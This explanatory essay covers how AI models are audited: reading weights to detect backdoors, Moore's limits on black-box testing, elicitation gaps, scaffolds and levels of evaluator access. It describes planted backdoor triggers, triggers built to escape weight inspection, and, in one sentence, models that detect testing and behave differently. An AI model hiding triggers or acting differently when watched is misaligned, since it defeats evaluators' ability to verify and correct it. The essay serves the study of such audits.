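Someone who can influence a network's training can plant such a fault, called a backdoor, in which a secret trigger in the input sets off unwanted behaviour. Goworek and colleagues trained a small language model, with 190 million weights, to write gibberish whenever it met a particular keyword. They gave Astra the weights of this model and of a clean one as text, with no way to run code, and asked which was poisoned. In other tests it had to choose between two adapters, small files of extra weights that change how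 a model behaves:

| What Astra had to pick out | Correct | Chance of doing at least as well by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| model poisoned afterwards | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| adapter that makes a model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 | 1% |

Astra never found the keyword or described the behaviour. With the first model, its evidence was a few rare symbols that the poisoned model had evidently learned about and the clean one had not. The symbols were a trace of the poisoning, but Astra took them for the trigger, when they probably came from the gibberish. With the second model, it usually concluded, wrongly, that someone had taught the model to stop early. On adapters with a backdoor, it did no better than guessing.

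It makes sense that detecting a change is easier than explaining one. An inspector can notice tampering if some statistic of the weights looks odd compared with a clean copy, though a clean copy may not be available. Finding the trigger requires tracing one input, among a vast number, through every layer to the behaviour.

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model specifically to read the weights of tiny networks, with about 2,000 weights each. The model failed when it had to work out a whole network's output in one go. When it only had to multiply by one set of weights at a time, and ordinary code did the rest, it predicted the outputs of unfamiliar networks with 99% accuracy.

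They then trained a reader to answer questions such as whether a network had unusually strong pathways. Its training data included damaged and lopsided networks but none with backdoors. Given one network with a standard backdoor and one without, it would give the backdoored network a higher suspicion score 93% of the time. Across four kinds of backdoor, some designed to escape detection, the figure was 81%. Simple statistical tests did very well on the backdoors they suited and no better than chance on others.

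At the setting that caught 94% of the standard backdoors, the reader also flagged 20% of clean networks. If 10 networks in 1,000 had a backdoor, the reader would flag about 9 of them and 198 clean ones, so only about one flagged network in 22 would have a backdoor. That may still be useful for deciding which networks to examine more closely. The researchers say that scaling the method to realistic models is the main unsolved problem.

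Nusrat and Nusrat hid triggers in three networks, and Claude found them in only one. Better readers of weights might find more, but Nusrat and Nusrat cite work showing that an attacker can build a trigger that no efficient inspection of the weights will reveal. A network can therefore pass any practical audit of its weights and still contain a hidden trigger.

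## What does testing add to inspection?

An inspector who can't find a trigger in a network's weights can still run the network and watch what it does. Running a device also checks things that someone who only inspects it has to take on trust. For example, a test of Thompson's evolved circuit includes the effects of cells that seem to act through the power supply, and a test of an installed program includes the effects of any mistakes the compiler made. Anyone who types a number into ELIZA will find the fault that makes it crash.

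Nobody can run every possible test. How much a limited number of tests can prove is a mathematical question, and the American mathematician Edward Moore answered much of it in 1956.

### Moore's sealed box

Moore imagined a finite-state machine in a sealed box. An experimenter can press its buttons and see its outputs, but can't look inside.

If the experimenter doesn't know how many states the machine could have, no finite set of tests can identify it. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) explains that if the longest test has $N$ inputs, the machine may behave correctly for the first $N$ and differently after that. For example, a calculator that passes every test of up to 1,000 key presses may still go wrong at the 1,001st.

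Moore proved that if two states of an $n$-state machine differ in behaviour at all, some sequence of at most $n - 1$ inputs will show it. For example, a money box that rings at every tenth coin has ten states, one for each number of coins since the last ring. To tell a box that has received no coins from a box that has received one, you have to put nine coins into each, and only the second box will ring.

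We can show that $n - 1$ is always enough by grouping the states according to their responses to single inputs, then to sequences of two inputs, then three, and so on. If any states differ at all, single inputs already separate them into at least two groups. Each increase in length either splits a group or changes nothing, and once an increase changes nothing, no later one will either. There can't be more than $n$ groups, so the last split comes at length $n - 1$ at the latest.

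The same argument works for two machines with at most $n$ states each, if we treat them as one machine with at most $2n$ states. If they behave differently when run from their starting states, some sequence of at most $2n - 1$ inputs will make them give different outputs. So anyone who knows that a box has at most $n$ states, and can restart it, can find out everything it will ever do by trying all sequences of $2n - 1$ inputs.

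Inspecting the hardware gives the maximum number of states, because $b$ bits of memory allow at most $2^b$. A toy with two buttons and three bits of memory has at most eight states, so the tester needs to try every sequence of 15 presses. There are $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ of them, and a robot that presses ten times a second would finish in under 14 hours. The result would be as conclusive as a proof. The tests show what the toy does, which the bit count alone doesn't, but without the count they would leave open what happens at the sixteenth press.

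The method soon becomes impractical. With one byte of memory, the toy could have 256 states, and there are about $10^{154}$ sequences of 511 presses.

Being able to restart the device also matters because, as Moore showed, an experiment can destroy the evidence it was meant to find. Suppose a box has three states and two buttons. Button A gives different outputs in states 1 and 2, but the same output and next state in states 1 and 3. Button B gives different outputs in states 1 and 3, but the same output and next state in states 1 and 2. If the box starts in state 1, the experimenter can never find that out without restarting it.

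### Complete sets of tests

Engineers usually have a specification and want to know whether a device matches it. Suppose a turnstile should unlock when someone inserts a coin and lock again after one person goes through. Extra coins before the push are wasted. The specification has two states, locked and unlocked, and these three tests check it, with a restart before each:

| Test | Correct response |
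|---|---|
| push, push | stays locked, stays locked |
| coin, coin, push | nothing, nothing, opens |
| coin, push, push | nothing, opens, stays locked |

Any device with at most two states that passes all three tests will always follow the specification. But a turnstile with a third state, for two coins in credit, also passes, even though it lets two people through after two coins. Detecting this requires a longer test: coin, coin, push, push.

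In the 1970s Vasilevskii and Chow independently found a general way to construct such sets. The tester estimates how many extra states, $e$, the device could have beyond those in the specification, and then builds each test from three parts:

1. inputs that should bring the device to some state in the specification;
2. any sequence of $e + 1$ further inputs;
3. inputs that distinguish the state it should now be in from the others.

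According to Larrauri and Bloem (2022), in *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions*, the number of tests is at most of the order of

$$s^2 \times i^{\,e+1}$$

where $s$ is the number of states in the specification and $i$ the number of different inputs. For the turnstile, the method gives $3 \times 2^e$ tests once we drop those that are just the beginning of a longer one:

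| Extra states allowed for | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 3 | 6 | 12 | 3,072 | 3.2 billion |

A program can easily have more than thirty extra states because, as Vaandrager and Melse point out, each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. A turnstile with one unexplained byte of memory could have 512 states instead of two. Allowing for all 510 extra states would take about $10^{154}$ tests.

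### A lock with a 20-digit code

Later researchers have reduced the number of tests in many practical cases, but not in the worst case. Moore's example of the worst case was a combination lock. For example, a device might have ten number keys and a lamp that stays off unless someone enters one particular sequence of 20 digits. The device only has to store how many digits of the code it has received correctly, from 0 to 20, so it has 21 states, which fit into five bits.

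Yannakakis (2006) states in lecture slides on testing that a tester must try $d^{\,n-1}$ combinations for a lock with $n$ states and $d$ inputs, which is $10^{20}$ here. At a million trials a second, the search could take about three million years, even though the tester knows that the device has only five bits of memory.

Someone who reads the program may see the passcode at a glance, because the program has to compare the user's digits with something. The maker can prevent this by storing only a scrambled version of the passcode, as computers normally do with passwords. The program then scrambles whatever the user types and compares the results. A reader can no longer work out the passcode, but can still see that there is a lock and what happens when it opens, which a tester can't learn from seeing a lamp that never lights.

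Most faults are not so well hidden. Vaandrager and Melse proved that some standard sets of tests catch far more faults than their inventors had shown, as long as every extra state is only a few inputs away from the states that the tests are sure to visit. One of their examples, a model of the software that handles network connections in the operating system FreeBSD, has 55 states and 13 inputs. A set of tests that allows for two extra states was already known to catch every fault in devices with up to 57 states. It also does so for devices with as many as 9,309 states if every extra state is within two inputs of one that the tests are sure to visit. That assumption is reasonable for accidental mistakes but poor for a device whose maker wanted to hide something, such as the lock, whose last state is 20 inputs deep.

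Random testing supports a weaker conclusion. If a device passes $N$ tests drawn at random from the inputs it will meet in use, we can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about $3/N$ of such inputs. After 3,000 passes, for example, the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. The same bound would hold for the lock, because hardly anyone will enter the code by chance, but it offers no protection against someone who knows the code.

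### What a failed test shows about an AI model

Nobody can test a language model completely. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ different prompts of only 20 tokens.

Success in a test therefore proves more than failure does. If a model solves a problem, it can solve it, unless the answer came from the examiner, as it did with Clever Hans, or from a copy of the question in the training data. If it fails, we know only that these inputs didn't bring the ability out. For example, most of the small Qwen model's failures before Astra's edit were weak evidence of how well it could do mathematics.

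Elicitation is the search for inputs, tools or adjustments that bring out what a system can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a particular test brings out and what the system can do. Researchers can measure how much scores rise when they put more effort into elicitation, but they can't measure the whole gap, because that would require knowing the best possible way to use the system.

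One simple way of trying harder is to let the model work for longer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token budgets than usual on five sets of tasks. The models could also submit up to 999 answers to each problem. In half of the runs they learned whether each answer was right, and in the other half they learned only that the system had saved it. The gains are in percentage points, averaged over the models:

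| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
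| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

A larger budget gives a model more room for further answers, so the last two columns overlap and can't be added together. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the study used only 12 of its problems, so 11.7 points is less than one and a half problems.

More importantly, a model got credit if any of its answers was right, but a user without an answer key wouldn't know which one to pick. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the model got feedback on whether it was right, and only 9.3 without feedback. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most of the tests. So the higher figures are good evidence of capability in the broad sense, but they exaggerate what an ordinary user would get.

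A test with a small fixed budget may hide more of a new model's ability than of an old one's. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at fairly small budgets, while the newer ones generally kept improving with larger budgets. On a set of 71 computer-security tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

### Scaffolds and prompts

A model that uses tools needs ordinary software, called a scaffold or harness, to run the tools, pass back the results and determine when to stop. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds with five models on questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold let the model alternate between thinking and acting, another had it write a plan first, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress.

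Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst on the harder questions. This excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The gap for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points. On the harder questions, the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from a structured scaffold, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. The simplest scaffold had somewhat different tools, so planning may not explain the whole difference.

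Earlier work found gaps of a similar size. Starace cites a 2025 comparison by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with more. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, which found in 2024 that the elicitation method mattered much more than the model version on certain tasks. METR treats its published figures as lower limits. It spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time adjusting scaffolds for two of the models it tested, and less on the others.

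More scaffolding is not always better. *Harness Engineering* (2026) reports an experiment in which Lin and colleagues added the parts of a scaffold separately. Long-term memory raised the score by 5.6 points and tools raised it by 3.3, but a new system prompt (the standing instructions) lowered it by 2.3. A model with a deliberately minimal scaffold has solved about 74% of SWE-Bench Verified, another set of software problems, so a strong model may need little help with such tasks.

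Changing only the prompt has mixed effects too. In *Humains-Junior* (2025), one standard set of instructions raised GPT-4o's factual accuracy from 73.5% to 85.3% but left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's almost unchanged, at 74.3% and 74.0%. With only 100 questions, differences of a few points could be due to chance, but GPT-4o's gain is probably too large to be chance.

Further training can raise scores far more. In the *Program-as-Weights* system, added weights multiplied a small model's score by more than seven. Such a result is harder to interpret because training can teach an ability as well as reveal one. A small adjustment that greatly improves scores across many problems suggests that the ability was already there. If the improvement took millions of solved examples, it is hard to tell how much of the ability was in the original weights.

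All these methods can reveal abilities that earlier tests missed, but none can establish the most a model can do. Failing with ten scaffolds gives an evaluator more reason to doubt an ability than failing with a single prompt, but an eleventh scaffold might still work. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, which makes their behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how they behave in use.

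### How much evaluators should see

In 2024 outside evaluators of the leading models could mostly just send inputs and read outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that they needed more, and distinguished several kinds of access:

| Access | What the evaluator can see or use | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| black-box | inputs and outputs | test questions, attacks by trial and error |
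| grey-box | some internal information, such as word probabilities | attacks guided by that information |
| white-box | weights and internal numbers, with the option of retraining | faster attacks, tracing mechanisms, searching for dormant abilities |
| outside-the-box | training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | tracing faults to their source, choosing better tests |

Black-box testers have to guess which inputs matter, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without correcting the underlying fault. The testers also can't study a model separately from the filters around it. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the model may be unable to answer it, or a filter may have blocked the answer, in which case the model could answer if somebody later removed the filter.

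White-box access also makes it easier to find inputs that reveal unwanted behavior. An evaluator can keep the weights fixed, calculate how the output changes with the input, and adjust the input until the model does something unwanted. Similarly, if the 20-digit lock clicked faintly at each correct digit, a tester could find the digits one at a time, in at most 200 trials instead of $10^{20}$. But not every network provides such clues, and someone who plants a trigger on purpose can try to design it without them.

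The opposing view is that behaviour is what matters and that testing is the best way to check it. Google told European lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues quote and call unsubstantiated. The 2026 audits of small medical networks partly support Google's claim, because running those networks worked at least as well as reading their weights, but such networks are unusually easy to test.

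Evaluators of large models still rely mainly on behavioural tests in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, where McFadyen works, reports progress by tasks completed. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models went from completing under 5% of hour-long software tasks in late 2023 to more than 40% about two years later. Nobody could have calculated those percentages from the models' weights. Neither McFadyen and colleagues nor Starace needed a model's weights to show that earlier scores had been too low.

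Access to a model's internals is most valuable when an evaluator wants to show that the model lacks a dangerous ability or hidden trigger, because tests that find neither are only weak evidence of absence. Reading the weights can't yet prove absence either, but it can help evaluators decide where to look and which inputs to try. Developers' worries about theft needn't prevent this access. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which evaluators can run any procedure they like on a model through a controlled interface but can't copy its weights.

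Even evaluators who have a model's weights usually finish with a test. Anthropic's researchers, for example, replaced a model's internal representation of Texas with that of California to check their account of how it names state capitals.
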